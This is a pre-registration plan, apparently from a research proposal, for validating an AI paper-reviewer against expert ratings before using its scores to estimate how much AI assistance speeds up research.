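The researchers should publish their plan before they see any scores from the main study. The plan should specify the smallest speedup worth detecting, the model version, the prompt, the number of runs, the form of the curve and how they will handle missing papers. The steps below start with the one that takes the least work. Their numerical limits are judgment calls, and other researchers could reasonably choose different ones, as long as they do so in advance.

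1. Test repeatability on about 30 pilot papers from both arms, using several prompts and models. Reject the reviewer if the planned average of runs has an intraclass correlation below 0.7, or if it gives most papers the same score.

2. Edit the same papers. Reject the reviewer if deleting a step that the argument needs doesn't lower the score, or lowers it much less in assisted papers. Also reject it if polishing the prose adds more than half of the points that the smallest speedup of interest would produce. For a speedup of 1.5 at 0.5 points per doubling, that limit is 0.15 points.

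3. Compare unassisted pilot papers from the shortest and longest time budgets, with expert ratings of both. Reject the reviewer if the experts' ratings rise with hours but its scores don't. If neither rises, choose a different task or give up on estimating a speedup.

4. Have experts independently rate about 40 pilot papers, with at least two experts for a third of them. If the experts barely agree with one another, fix the rating instructions before going further. Reject the reviewer if its correlation with them within each arm averages less than 0.3, because it would then save almost no expert time. A reviewer with a true correlation of 0.5 would fail this test only about 7% of the time.

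5. Run the main study, then have experts rate a random sample of papers from each arm and estimate the reviewer's average error in each. Rule out the uncorrected score as the main result if the 95% interval for the difference in errors includes a bias as large as the smallest gap of interest. If errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, 20 ratings per arm leave a margin of 0.62 points, which is worth a factor of 2.4. Ruling out a bias of 0.25 points takes at least 120 ratings per arm.

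6. Calculate the gap once, with the correction from the expert sample, and convert it into a factor using the unassisted curve. Report the raw, corrected and expert-only estimates together, with intervals that include the uncertainty in the slope.

The plan should also limit how many reviewers the researchers may try and require new expert ratings for each attempt at step 4. After two or three failures, they should drop the review score and spend the rest of the grading budget on experts.
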